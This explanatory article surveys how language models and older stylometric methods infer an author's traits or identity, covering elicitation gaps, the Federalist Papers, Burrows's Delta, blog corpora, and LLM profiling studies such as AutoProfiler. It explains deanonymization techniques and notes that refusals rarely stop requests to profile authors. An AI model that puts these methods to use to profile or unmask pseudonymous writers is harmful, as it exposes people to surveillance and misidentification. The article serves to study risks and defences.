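# How easily language models can be made to infer who wrote a text, and what protects the author

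## What it means to infer an author's traits or identity, and for that ability to be latent

Writing contains information about its writer. Some of it is deliberate, but a regional word, a complaint about local roadworks or a habit with commas can also reveal things the writer didn't mean to share. Scholars and police have long used such traces to describe or identify the people who wrote unsigned texts. Large language models, the systems that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of this work in seconds on any text a user pastes in. How well they appear to do it depends partly on how the user asks, so a test with poor prompts can understate what a model can do.

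Take an invented post, which someone has left on a public forum under a pseudonym:

> Back on nights this week and the tram is a bus again until March. Twenty-six years on the wards and I still can't sleep in daylight. At least the allotment's quiet at 8am.

The author gives no age, city or name. But twenty-six years of hospital work suggests someone in their mid-forties or older, "allotment" points to Britain, and only a handful of British cities run trams. A closure that lasts until March may narrow those to one. A reader who took the author for a nurse might also guess that she is a woman, since most British nurses are, though that guess rests more on nurses in general than on this author. A further search might find a gardening forum account whose owner complains about the same closure and the same bad sleep, and a local newspaper report that names a night nurse who won a prize for leeks.

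Language models can make inferences of this kind. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a comment about getting stuck at a junction while waiting for a "hook turn", and the model placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make that manoeuvre. The title refers to an older worry, that models repeat private data from their training text. Unlike memorization, which can expose only what was in that text, inference also works on newly written posts.

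### Four tasks and their answers

Researchers have a separate name for each step in the example. The steps are easiest to tell apart by the answers they produce.

| Task | Question | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | What is the author like? | A trait with a value, such as "age: 45–55" |
| Authorship attribution | Who wrote this? | A name or username |
| Authorship verification | Did one person write both texts? | Yes or no |
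| Deanonymization | Whose account is this? | A link from an account to a person, or to another account |

Attribute inference, which older work calls author profiling, means guessing a trait of the author that the text does not state. Attribution means identifying the author. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) separates closed-set attribution, where the true author is always on a list of candidates, from open-set attribution, where the author may be missing from the list and the method has to detect that. Naming an author without a list is harder still.

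Verification is often the task that matters in a legal dispute, where the question is whether a particular suspect wrote a particular text. *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (2026), a survey of methods for identifying programmers from their code, found that researchers mostly study attribution instead, because labelled data are easier to get and results are easier to score.

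Deanonymization can use any of the other tasks. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes it as building a profile of the anonymous person from their posts, then matching that profile to a known identity. The match can identify the person behind an account, find a known person's hidden account, or link two accounts. The paper's method relies mainly on clues in what people write about, like the tram closure, rather than on stylometry, which measures writing style and would use clues like a missing apostrophe.

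### Models, prompts and weights

A language model starts as a base model, which its developer trains only to predict text. Anything that helps the model place the author of the forum post in Britain and in a hospital also helps it predict the next line. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some of them. Post-training can take a great deal of human labour. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 2 chat models used nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million human preference judgements.

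The simplest way to use a model is zero-shot prompting, asking the question with no worked examples. In few-shot prompting, the user first shows the model some posts with the right answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, made the comparison standard by testing eight models with no example, with one and with several. Neither kind of prompting changes the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, whereas fine-tuning changes them by training the model further on examples of the task.

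Which of these methods someone can use depends on their access to the model. Most people use a model through an interface, sending text to the provider's computers and getting text back. The provider can refuse a request, watch for misuse or close the account. Other developers publish the model's weights (its parameters) and cannot take back copies that people have downloaded. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune the model on their own computers or fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a trait from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text).

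### Latent ability and the elicitation gap

A latent ability is something that a model can do with suitable prompting or slight training but does not show by default. Elicitation is any method that gets the model to show it. The elicitation gap is the difference in accuracy:

elicitation gap = accuracy after the best available elicitation − accuracy with a plain prompt

Wen and colleagues tested Llama base models on two tasks unrelated to authorship. Zero-shot, the models scored about 60% at telling true answers from common misconceptions and 48% at judging whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. Models fine-tuned on golden labels, the correct answers that come with a dataset, scored 92% and 78%, roughly 30 points higher on each task. Internal Coherence Maximization, a method that has the model find its own labels, came within about a point of both fine-tuned scores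 without human labels, and did about as well on a test of guessing a blogger's gender.

Some of the failures behind such a gap are trivial. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, advises testers to separate "spurious" bottlenecks, which they can easily fix, from "real" ones with no obvious fix. For example, a bottleneck is spurious if the model writes an essay when the scoring program requires one word. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists more involved remedies, such as giving the model access to external tools or picking the best of several answers. It also cites research in which better elicitation was worth as much as five to twenty times more training compute.

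The word "available" in the definition matters because people have sometimes drawn latent abilities out of models long after release, as *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes. A measured gap is therefore a minimum, and a small one may only mean that nobody has found the right method yet. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) goes further and argues that a score reported without explaining how it was elicited describes a test configuration, not what "AI" can do. It found that only about a fifth of full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

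### Eliciting or teaching?

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on 100,000 forum posts, each labeled by whether its author is over forty, and accuracy on new posts rises from 50% to 80%. Did the training bring out an ability the model already had, or teach it a new one?

The scores cannot settle it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent ability and an absent one can look the same in a plain test, and that both can improve as the data grow. They propose to look at how much the model takes from the labels on the way. Before it trains on each example, the model predicts the label, and the prediction has a cost in bits: 1 bit if the model gave the right label a probability of one half, less if it gave more. Excess description length adds up how much each label cost beyond what a new label costs, on average,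 once training is over:

EDL = sum over all training labels of (cost just before training on that label − average cost of a new label for the finished model)

A made-up example illustrates the hard case. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 1 bit per label, and one that is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence has an average loss of about 0.72 bits. If a model's loss drops from 1 bit to 0.72 after the first twenty posts and stays there, its excess is 20 × 0.28, or 5.6 bits. If another model's loss falls in a straight line over the whole dataset of 100,000 posts, its excess is 100,000 × 0.14, or 14,000 bits. Both models start at 50% accuracy and finish at 80% on the same data, but the first looks like elicitation and the second like teaching.

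Twenty labels may have such a large effect because the model already holds several possible rules. Donoway and colleagues describe a learner like this, for which one well-chosen example can rule out all but the right rule. The measure depends on the training procedure, though, and an early drop may only mean that the model has learned the format of the answers. Real cases can also combine a quick gain at first with slow learning afterward.

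*Bits That Count* found, across several families of models, that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level of performance, and sometimes only a single example. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between an untouched model and a fully fine-tuned one. A model might also learn a task quickly because the task is easy. To check for this, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) runs the same restricted training on control models of similar size that are believed to lack the behaviour. If the controls learn it just as fast, quick learning is not evidence that the behaviour was hidden.

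A latent ability may make it easier to infer the traits of the forum post's author. Someone who has to teach a model the ability needs a large set of posts by people whose traits are on record, but if the ability is latent, they may need only access to the model and a few examples.

### How to read the results

Accuracy means little unless we know how accurate guessing would be. Random guessing is right 50% of the time when choosing between two equally common traits, but only 0.01% of the time when choosing among 10,000 authors. When one trait is more common, always guessing that trait does better than 50%. If 70% of the authors in a dataset are men, a program that always answers "man" is right 70% of the time.

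Top-1 accuracy counts only the model's first guess, while top-3 accuracy gives credit if any of its first three guesses is right. Staab and colleagues reported 85.5% top-1 and 95.2% top-3 accuracy for GPT-4 over eight kinds of trait. Three guesses help much more with a trait that has few possible values than with a city. Members of the research team set the correct answers by reading the profiles, and the main test used only labels of which they were at least "quite certain", so the scores describe traits that a careful human could also find. The test had 1,066 labels for 520 people, about a quarter of the 4,160 there would be if each person had a label for all eight traits.

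Two further measures separate kinds of error. Precision is the share of the guesses made that are right, and recall is the share of all targets correctly found. They can be far apart when the trait is rare. Say that 2% of 10,000 people have some trait, and that a classifier is right about 90% of those who have it and 90% of those who do not:

| | Have the trait | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
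| People | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |

The recall is 90%. The precision is 180 out of 1,160, or 15.5%, so more than five in six of the people flagged do not have the trait. A program that never flagged anybody would be 98% accurate but would find no one with the trait. To raise precision to 90% at the same recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only 20 of the 9,800 people without the trait, an error rate of about 0.2%. If half the population had the trait, the original classifier would have a precision of 90%.

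The same arithmetic governs the search for a person, where the rare event is that the person is among the candidates at all. Lermen and colleagues write precision as a function of π, the share of searches that have a true match to find:

precision = π × hits ÷ (π × hits + π × wrong matches + (1 − π) × false alarms)

Here "hits" and "wrong matches" are rates among searches that have a true match, and "false alarms" is the rate at which the method names someone when no true match exists. With π at 0.02, hits at 0.9, no wrong matches and false alarms at 0.1, the formula gives 15.5% again. A searcher can raise that figure by answering only when the evidence is strong, but this usually lowers recall somewhat.

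Abstaining works only if the method can distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence should be correct. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked models to identify who wrote a single text. On recent public writing, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was underconfident, stating an average confidence of 17% but getting 27% right. Its confidence still separated correct answers from wrong ones well. It gave a quarter of its answers at 25% confidence or more, and 87% of those were correct. These correct answers made up roughly four-fifths of everything it got right.

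### The argument under test

The case that language models put authors at risk, and at more risk than ordinary tests suggest, rests on six premises.

1. **Text carries the signal.** What people write, and how they write it, varies with their traits and identity, even when they mean to stay anonymous.
2. **Models have learned it.** Training to predict text has left them able to connect such clues with traits, and some texts with particular people.
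3. **Plain prompting hides part of the ability.** A user who simply asks gets a refusal or a worse answer than the model could give.
4. **The rest comes out cheaply.** It takes no labels or only a few, and a modest amount of computing.
5. **The results are accurate enough to harm people.** Correct inferences can expose someone, and wrong ones can do damage too, as the 980 people on the list above might find.
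6. **Present defences leave the way open.** Neither what authors can do to their own text nor what providers and platforms do stops the inference.

The premises are not equally important. Without the first two, there is nothing to infer, or nothing in the model to infer it with. The third and fourth concern how far testing understates the problem. If plain prompting revealed everything a model could infer, authors would be no safer, but a provider could measure their full exposure with a simple test before releasing the model. The fifth depends on the use as much as on the model, since a precision of 15.5% would be useless as proof but might still be enough for somebody drawing up a list of people to watch.

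## What statistical analysis of writing could show before large language models

From the 1960s to the early 2020s, statisticians, literary scholars and computer scientists counted words in political essays, novels and blogs. They found that the counts could often identify an author or suggest the author's age and gender. Much of the evidence for the first premise, that a text carries information about its author, comes from this work. But these methods needed a lot of labelled text, and their accuracy often fell sharply when the kind of writing changed.

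### The Federalist Papers

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 77 anonymous essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Lists attributed to Hamilton and to Madison later gave different authors for twelve of them, and historians argued over who wrote those twelve well into the twentieth century. The two men wrote in much the same style, with sentences averaging 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison.

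In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) looked at individual words instead. The most useful were function words, small words such as "by", "to" and "on" that hold a sentence together. They turn up in every text, and their rates depend much less on the subject than the rate of a word like "war", which a writer uses often in an essay about armies and hardly at all in one about voting. Few writers think about how often they use function words. Hamilton used "upon" about three times in every thousand words, and Madison about once in six thousand.

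To combine the words, the two statisticians used Bayes' theorem, which gives the shift in the odds that a piece of evidence justifies:

final odds for Hamilton = initial odds × (probability of the word count if Hamilton wrote the essay ÷ probability if Madison did)

Suppose Hamilton uses "also" once every 4,000 words on average and Madison once every 2,000, and a disputed 2,000-word essay contains it four times. The probability of that count is 0.0153 if Madison wrote the essay and 0.00158 if Hamilton did, a ratio of about ten to one in Madison's favour. Someone who began with odds of 999 to 1 for Hamilton would still favour him, at about 100 to 1. But if the words vary independently, their ratios multiply, and thirty weak clues can outweigh almost any initial opinion. Mosteller and Wallace narrowed 165 candidate words to thirty, and estimated each man's rates from about 94,000 words of Hamilton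 and 114,000 of Madison.

Mosteller and Wallace attributed all twelve essays to Madison. The odds were weakest for No. 55, at 80 to 1 after a correction for known exaggerations in the method, and next weakest for No. 56, at 800 to 1. For most of the others, the uncorrected odds were over a million to one. Mosteller and Wallace thought that even odds of thousands to one could be too high, because somebody might have made a mistake in the calculations or one man might have heavily revised the other's draft. Individual words could also mislead. No. 51 contains "whilst", a word typical of Madison, twice, but Hamilton added one of the two while preparing a later edition.

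A simpler analysis in the same paper gives the best evidence for function words. The statisticians chose and weighted twenty words using half of the essays whose authors they knew, then tested them on the other half. The words separated all 48 new essays correctly, although the gap between the two authors' average scores fell from 6.9 standard deviations to 4.5. "Upon" did slightly better on the new essays, while the common function words became somewhat less effective. More meaningful words, such as "destruction" and "language", became much less effective, probably because they had reflected the topics of the first half. The gap fell from 2.7 standard deviations to 0.9 for one group of these words and from 1.3 to 0.3 for another.

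Rudman (2012) disputes the verdict on the twelve essays, arguing that Hamilton and Madison wrote many of them, and perhaps all, together. A test that chooses between two sole authors cannot identify joint work, however high the odds it gives for one of them. The study's method has held up better than its verdict. Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, recommended the book-length version as an introduction to the field more than forty years after it first appeared.

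### Burrows's Delta

The Federalist method took a great deal of statistical work for each new pair of authors. In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows introduced a measure called Delta that anyone with a spreadsheet can apply to a whole list of candidates. It starts with the most frequent words in the entire collection of texts, 150 of them in Burrows's own demonstration, and converts each word's frequency in each text into a z-score:

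z = (frequency in this text − average frequency across all texts) ÷ standard deviation of the frequency across all texts

A z-score of 1.0 means that the text uses the word one standard deviation more than average. Delta is the mean absolute difference between the z-scores of two texts:

Delta = average over all the words of |z in the disputed text − z in the candidate's text|

The candidate with the smallest Delta is the likeliest author. Here is a made-up case with only three words:

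| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed text | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.2 | |
| Author A | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Author B | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.97 |

Author A differs from the disputed text by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.20. Author B differs by 1.6, 1.2 and 0.1, which average 0.97, so the method picks A.

Without the z-scores, a very common word like "the" would outweigh the rest. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026) point out in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* that subtracting one text's z-score for a word from another's cancels out the average, leaving the difference in frequency divided by the standard deviation. A difference of one use per thousand words therefore counts ten times as much for a word whose rate has a standard deviation of 0.2 per thousand as for one with a standard deviation of 2. Words that most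 writers use at nearly the same rate get the most weight, so a writer who uses one of them unusually often or rarely stands out.

Burrows tested Delta on 32 long poems from Restoration England, half by poets on the list of candidates and half by others. It identified the right poet for 15 of the 16 poems by listed poets and correctly placed 15 of the other 16 outside the list. Hoover, in *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'*, then tried it on American novels from around 1900, using samples of about 25,000 words. With one known novel by each of 22 authors, it attributed at best 19 of 20 further novels correctly. To get that result, Hoover had to drop every word that had more than 70% of its occurrences in a single book, which removed much of the vocabulary tied to one plot. The novel it got wrong was by Ellen Glasgow, written about ten years after the one used as her known sample.

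Delta did less well on the novels at rejecting authors who were not on the list. Some novels by listed authors got a higher Delta than some by outsiders, so no cut-off separated the two groups. Some candidate always has the smallest Delta, even when the real author is not on the list. This is a bigger problem for an anonymous post than for a novel with a short list of plausible authors.

Scholars still use Delta, which is one of the two methods in the 2026 study *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* Most systems built for accuracy now train a classifier on labelled texts, according to Pronin and Kazartsev, but Delta remains central to exploratory work in literature because a scholar can see which words produced a given distance.

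### A hundred thousand blogs

In a survey of the field, Stamatatos (2009) criticized early attribution studies for often using whole books, usually considering two or three candidate authors, and not controlling for topic. Identifying an anonymous blogger from a few posts is much harder, because there is much less text and there are far more candidates.

Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, tested author identification on 100,000 blogs. They took three random posts from one blog, treated them as anonymous, and had a program rank all the blogs by how likely each was to be the source. The program turned each post into about 1,200 numbers, including the frequency of capitalised words, the number of words that occur only once, the rates of function words and some measures of sentence grammar. The researchers removed signatures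 and excluded words that would reveal the topic.

Narayanan's own account of the work, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), gives the example of "since" and "because". People differ in how often they choose one over the other, but this preference typically gives less than one bit of information about who they are. Identifying one blog out of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so the program has to combine many such habits.

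The program's first guess was right 20% of the time, compared with 0.001% for random guessing. In 35% of cases, the right blog was among its top twenty guesses, few enough for a person to check by hand. Accuracy fell to about 7.5% with one anonymous post instead of three, and rose to 25% with ten. The program had an average of about twenty other posts per blogger to learn from, and it was right 30–35% of the time for bloggers with forty or fifty.

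Letting the program answer only when it was confident helped even more. It was then right over 80% of the time and still found half of the authors it had found before. It named somebody for about one anonymous sample in eight. This could be very useful to an investigator with thousands of anonymous blogs to get through, but someone trying to identify one particular blogger would usually get no answer.

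The 80% is probably too high for a real search, because the true author was always among the 100,000, which makes π equal to 1 in the precision formula from the previous section. On the open web, a searcher often can't know whether the author has written anything else under a name, and if the author hasn't, any confident answer is a false alarm.

The researchers also tried to match whole blogs to other blogs by the same person, which might differ in subject or tone. They found about 2,000 such pairs through Google profiles that listed more than one blog. Accuracy fell to about 12%. Letting the method abstain raised precision to a little over 50% but halved recall. Even in this test, the bloggers had linked their blogs publicly, so they had no obvious reason to disguise their style. Narayanan expected that disguising it would defeat the method.

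### Learning what style is

Narayanan and colleagues had to choose their 1,200 features in advance, but later systems learn features from data. *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (2021) introduced one such system, LUAR, a neural network that turns a batch of texts into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts the network until texts by the same author get similar embeddings and texts by different authors get dissimilar ones. To compare two batches of text, a user measures how close their embeddings are, much as with Delta.

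The labels for this training are very easy to collect, because they only have to show which texts share an author, and any website with usernames already records that. The network also needs no further training to handle authors who weren't in its training data, so anyone with a few posts from an anonymous account and a few from a named one can compare them. A close match is only meaningful, though, if the network has learned features that carry over to new authors.

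The paper tested that with Amazon reviews, fan fiction and comments from the discussion site Reddit, training on some of them and testing on another. Some combinations worked surprisingly well and others did not. In a similar test in *Layered Insights* (2025), LUAR ranked the right author of a set of Reddit comments among its top eight candidates 61% of the time when it had trained on Reddit comments and Amazon reviews, but only 20% of the time when it had trained on Amazon reviews and fan fiction. A newer model in the same paper, which uses all the layers of the network rather than only the last, raised these scores from 61% to 64% and from 20% to 30%.

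*Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (2026) describes LUAR's approach as robust across topics and domains. That description seems generous given a drop from 61% to 20%, although 20% is still far better than chance.

### Style or topic?

A system might do worse on a different website for at least two reasons. People may change how they write, so that someone who is chatty on Reddit writes reviews in full sentences. The system may also have relied partly on topic rather than on style alone. If one person posts about motorcycles and another about knitting, a program can tell them apart without considering their style, and it will appear to work very well when tested on more of their posts about the same topics.

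*Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) examined whether embeddings like LUAR's capture style. Training on a diverse set of authors is supposed to favour features that stay the same over time, such as style, rather than those that change, such as topic. But according to the paper, it may not be possible to separate the two completely. Some features are hard to classify as either. For example, a writer who says "the wards" instead of "the hospital" reveals something about both their vocabulary and their occupation.

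The practical test is to change the subject or genre and measure how much accuracy drops. PAN, a long-running series of text analysis competitions in which research teams submit programs to be tested on a common set of texts, has done this several times. *Overview of the Author Identification Task at PAN-2018* (Kestemont, Tschuggnall and colleagues, 2018) describes an attribution contest in which the known and disputed texts came from different domains. In the 2020 verification contest, described in *Overview of the Cross-Domain Authorship Verification*, each program received only two texts, which could differ in genre or subject, and had to give the probability that one person had written both. It could decline to answer by giving exactly 0.5. In a 2016 contest, teams trained programs on tweets to predict age and gender, then had to predict them for people who wrote in other genres.

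Outside PAN, Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016) measured the fall most clearly, using text from blogs, Twitter and Reddit. Standard methods were right 83.5% of the time when the known and disputed texts came from the same kind of site, but only 34.3% of the time when they came from different kinds. Methods adapted to the problem raised accuracy to as much as 70%, so much of the signal was still there, but the standard methods missed it. Ma, Le and colleagues, in *CROSSNEWS*, likewise say that authorship models have historically carried over poorly to new domains, and they built a benchmark from news articles and social media posts by the same writers to study the problem.

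Even a test designed to stop a program from relying on topic may fail. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, a 2024 paper, argues that topics with different labels can overlap. For example, two fan fiction communities with different names may both write about wizards and boarding schools. A program that has learned to use subject matter can then still score well on supposedly new topics.

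Knowing whether a method relies on topic or style helps to predict when it will fail. A nurse who posts about work on one account and gardening on another is fairly safe from a method that relies on topic, but separate subjects offer less protection against one that relies on style. Narayanan and colleagues excluded topics so that they could measure style alone. It may make no difference to the author which one identifies them, and someone trying to unmask a blogger would use both.

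### Age and gender from blogs

The same question comes up with traits, since age and gender affect both how people write and what they write about. *The Blog Authorship Corpus* was the main early resource for studying these traits. Jonathan Schler, Moshe Koppel, Shlomo Argamon and James Pennebaker published it with a 2006 paper on how age and gender affect blogging. They gathered 681,288 posts by 19,320 people from blogger.com in August 2004, averaging about 35 posts and 7,250 words per person. The bloggers reported their own gender, age, industry and star sign. Wen and colleagues later used the corpus to test Internal Coherence Maximization on gender.

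The 2006 classifier combined features of style, such as function words, parts of speech and blog slang, with the content words that best separated the groups. It got gender right about 80% of the time and age group about 76%. Always guessing the same gender would have been right 50% of the time, because the researchers included equal numbers of men and women, and always guessing the largest age group would have been right 43% of the time.

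The age result is less impressive than it looks because the corpus has only three age groups, 13–17, 23–27 and 33–47. It therefore doesn't test whether a classifier can tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, and none of the groups is correct for a 20-year-old. Researchers who tried to separate LiveJournal bloggers under 18 from those over 18 did no better than always choosing the larger group.

In *Mining the Blogosphere*, Argamon, Koppel and colleagues studied over 140 million words of blogs and found that age and gender affected both style and content. They described the main difference as whether people wrote more about the outside world or about themselves and their relationships. Men used more articles and prepositions, and women used more pronouns. Mosteller and Wallace had warned that pronouns depend dangerously on context. Someone writing about an argument with a sister, for example,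 needs many more pronouns than someone reviewing a graphics card. A classifier that counts pronouns may therefore be detecting the subject of the post, even though pronouns are function words.

When members of the team later tested the two kinds of feature separately, content words predicted gender slightly better than style did, and age clearly better. Teenagers wrote about homework and people in their thirties about taxes. Such clues work well unless the writer's topic is typical of another age group, as when a teacher blogs about homework.

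### How much text and how many labels

The methods differ widely in what they need:

| Method | Labels | Text per author | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federalist study (1963) | 98 texts by two known authors | About 94,000 words of Hamilton and 114,000 of Madison | All twelve disputed essays to Madison |
| Delta on novels (2004) | One novel by each of 22 authors | About 25,000 words per novel | 19 of 20 novels correct at best |
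| Internet-scale attribution (2012) | Which blog each post came from, for 100,000 blogs | About 20 known posts, 3 anonymous posts | First guess right 20% of the time |
| LUAR (2021) | Usernames on a very large set of texts | A batch of posts, with no new training | Right author in the top eight 61% of the time on Reddit, 20% without Reddit in training |
| Blog traits (2006) | Stated age and gender of 19,320 people | About 7,250 words | About 80% for gender, 76% for age group |

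The percentages are not comparable with one another, since picking one blog out of 100,000 is far harder than choosing between two genders.

Attribution and attribute inference also need different data. To name an author, each of these methods needs other text by that author, so none can name somebody who has never published anything under a name. A trait classifier needs labels from other people, and gathering them was the hardest part of building one. Anyone can run a classifier trained on 19,320 bloggers who stated their gender on the writing of a stranger who never has.

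### What the labels measure

The gender and age labels in *The Blog Authorship Corpus* are what bloggers had entered in their blogger.com profiles by August 2004, and nobody checked them. If a 15-year-old claimed to be 25, a classifier that guesses 15 is marked wrong. The corpus has only two values for gender, so a non-binary blogger is either missing or in the wrong group. An accuracy of 80% therefore means that 80% of the classifier's guesses matched the profiles. Most profiles were presumably true, so this is still decent evidence that blogs reveal gender.

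A more serious gap is that the corpus includes only people who stated both their age and their gender. It leaves out those who didn't, perhaps because they did not want readers to know. These are the people whom attribute inference would expose, since the others' profiles already state this information. They may write just like the others or take more care about what they reveal, but we can't determine which from the corpus.

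Dong Nguyen and colleagues raised a deeper objection in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (2014), concluding that age and gender in language are partly social. People use language to present themselves in ways that need not match their recorded age or sex. In an online game the researchers built, thousands of players guessed the age and gender of Twitter users from their tweets alone. More than 10% of the users wrote in a way that the crowd did not associate with their sex, and players often underestimated the age of older users.

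This suggests that some errors will persist however good the statistics get, though a program might exceed 90% accuracy by finding clues that the players missed. A classifier learns what is typical of a group and applies it to individuals, some of whom are not typical. At 80% accuracy, it would be wrong about nearly 3,900 of the 19,320 bloggers. If a man writes a blog much like the average woman's, analyzing more of his posts will only increase the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer.

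The mistakes are probably not spread evenly across age groups either. Argamon and colleagues found that the features that become more common with age are the ones men use more than women at any age. A gender classifier that ignores age would therefore tend to misclassify some older women as men and some teenage boys as girls.

How often a classifier's guesses are wrong also depends on the makeup of the group, as with the rare trait in the previous section. The corpus has equal numbers of men and women, but few real forums do. On a forum with 900 men and 100 women, a classifier that correctly identifies 80% of each would be wrong about nearly seven in ten of the people it labeled as women.

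## What language models infer about an author when simply asked

Blog-era classifiers could guess only the traits they had been trained to guess, but a general-purpose language model needs no such training. In 2023, Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a hundred tweets from each of 1,900 people and asked for each writer's gender. It was right 90.2% of the time. The best comparable entry in a 2018 PAN contest, a program trained on 3,000 labelled Twitter users, had reached 82.2%. The comparison is rough because Staab's team could not get the contest's test set and drew the same number of people from its training data instead.

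### The Reddit study of 2023

Staab and colleagues built a dataset for their main experiment because no public one combined many author traits with ordinary forum language. They sampled 520 Reddit users who had commented between 2012 and early 2016 in communities likely to contain personal details, such as those for particular cities. For most users, the comments totaled less than a page and a half.

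Two members of the team spent a week reading the comments and labelling as many of eight traits as they could: age, gender, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They rated each label from 1 to 5 for certainty and for difficulty, and could search the web for the hardest ones. They also saw which community each comment came from, whereas GPT-4 saw only the comments and their dates. When a second person relabelled about a quarter of the data, the two labellers agreed on 222 of 246 labels.

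GPT-4's accuracy was 85.5% overall but varied widely by trait. Its first guess was right for 97.8% of the gender labels and 86.2% of the locations, which it had to name without a list of options. It did worst on income, at 62.5%, but there were only 40 income labels. Some of its apparent mistakes may have been made by the readers who assigned the labels. GPT-4 matched 92.7% of the labels that two people had agreed on, though those were probably also the easier cases.

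The team then ran the comments through a commercial anonymizer from Microsoft, which replaced the names, places, dates, ages and numbers it detected with asterisks. GPT-4 still got 55% of the locations right.

### Facts, clues and style

How a model can locate someone after a tool has deleted the place names depends on the kind of evidence left in the text. Take another invented post:

> It is Thursday again and my plate ends in 2, so the car stays at home. My daughter says to walk, as I am 58 and not 90. I shall walk and complain.

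The author states the age in the text, so an anonymizer only has to delete it. A model can simply copy it, which strictly speaking is not attribute inference.

The number plate is a clue that needs world knowledge. Mexico City keeps many cars with plates ending in 1 or 2 off the road on Thursdays. São Paulo has a similar rule, but it restricts cars with plates ending in 2 on Mondays. A reader who knows both rules would guess Mexico City, and a tool that deletes only place names would leave the clue in.

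The post's style, apart from its subject, includes the word "shall", complete sentences, and commas around "therefore". From these, a model might infer that the writer is older or highly educated. It would be right about the age in this case, but a teenager who reads a lot of old novels could write the same way.

The difficulty ratings show roughly what the Reddit study measured. Of its 1,184 labels, 311 were at the easiest level, where a writer might mention having a master's degree, and 561 were at the next level, where a writer might recall being six years old during the 1969 moon landing. Only 89 were at the two hardest levels. The readers could label a trait only if something in the comments pointed to it, so the study mostly tested inference from clues, along with many nearly stated facts, and very little inference from writing style alone.

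### Newer models and newer tests

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its 2023 scores don't show what models can do today. Staab and colleagues never released their Reddit data, because it was too personal, so anyone testing later models needed a substitute. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) provided one, called SynthPAI, in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*. They gave language models 300 invented profiles and had them write 7,823 comments on a simulated forum. People who tried to tell these comments from real Reddit comments were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

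The models that wrote the SynthPAI texts had instructions to hint at their profiles' traits without stating them, so SynthPAI is a purer test of inference from clues than the Reddit data. GPT-4 scored 76%, the highest of the 18 models tested but about ten points below its score on the Reddit data.

The invented profiles also provided the correct answers, which the Reddit study lacked. Human readers' labels matched the profiles only 83% of the time. Some of the Reddit labels were therefore probably wrong too, and GPT-4 may sometimes have been marked correct for making the same mistake as a human reader. The final version of SynthPAI keeps only the labels that matched the profiles, so it still leaves out traits that no reader could work out.

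Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, tried the 2023 prompt on SynthPAI with OpenAI's GPT-5. They compared it with their own system, AutoProfiler, which divides the work among several copies of a model. The copies read comments in small batches, collect possible traits and then reconcile the contradictions. These are the percentages of correct answers:

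| Trait | GPT-4, Reddit | GPT-4, SynthPAI | GPT-5, SynthPAI | GPT-5 with AutoProfiler, SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97.8 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 95.7 |
| Place of birth | 92.7 | 88.0 | 89.4 | 94.8 |
| Relationship status | 91.5 | 79.2 | 81.5 | 92.5 |
| Location | 86.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 89.7 |
| Age | 78.3 | 69.4 | 71.9 | 84.8 |
| Occupation | 71.6 | 73.9 | 78.2 | 97.5 |
| Education | 67.8 | 73.0 | 75.2 | 83.5 |
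| Income | 62.5 | 66.7 | 68.4 | 78.9 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5 beat GPT-4 by an average of 2.4 points. AutoProfiler added another 9.4. GPT-4 with AutoProfiler did better than GPT-5 with the plain prompt on all eight traits, so the method made more difference than the newer model. This 9.4-point elicitation gap gives the third premise some support, but simply asking already reveals most of what AutoProfiler finds.

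Refusals also did little to hide what the models could infer. Google's PaLM 2 models refused most often in 2023, declining about one request in nine. *Stop Tracking Me!* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that requests to infer details about an author look harmless enough to get past the models' safety training.

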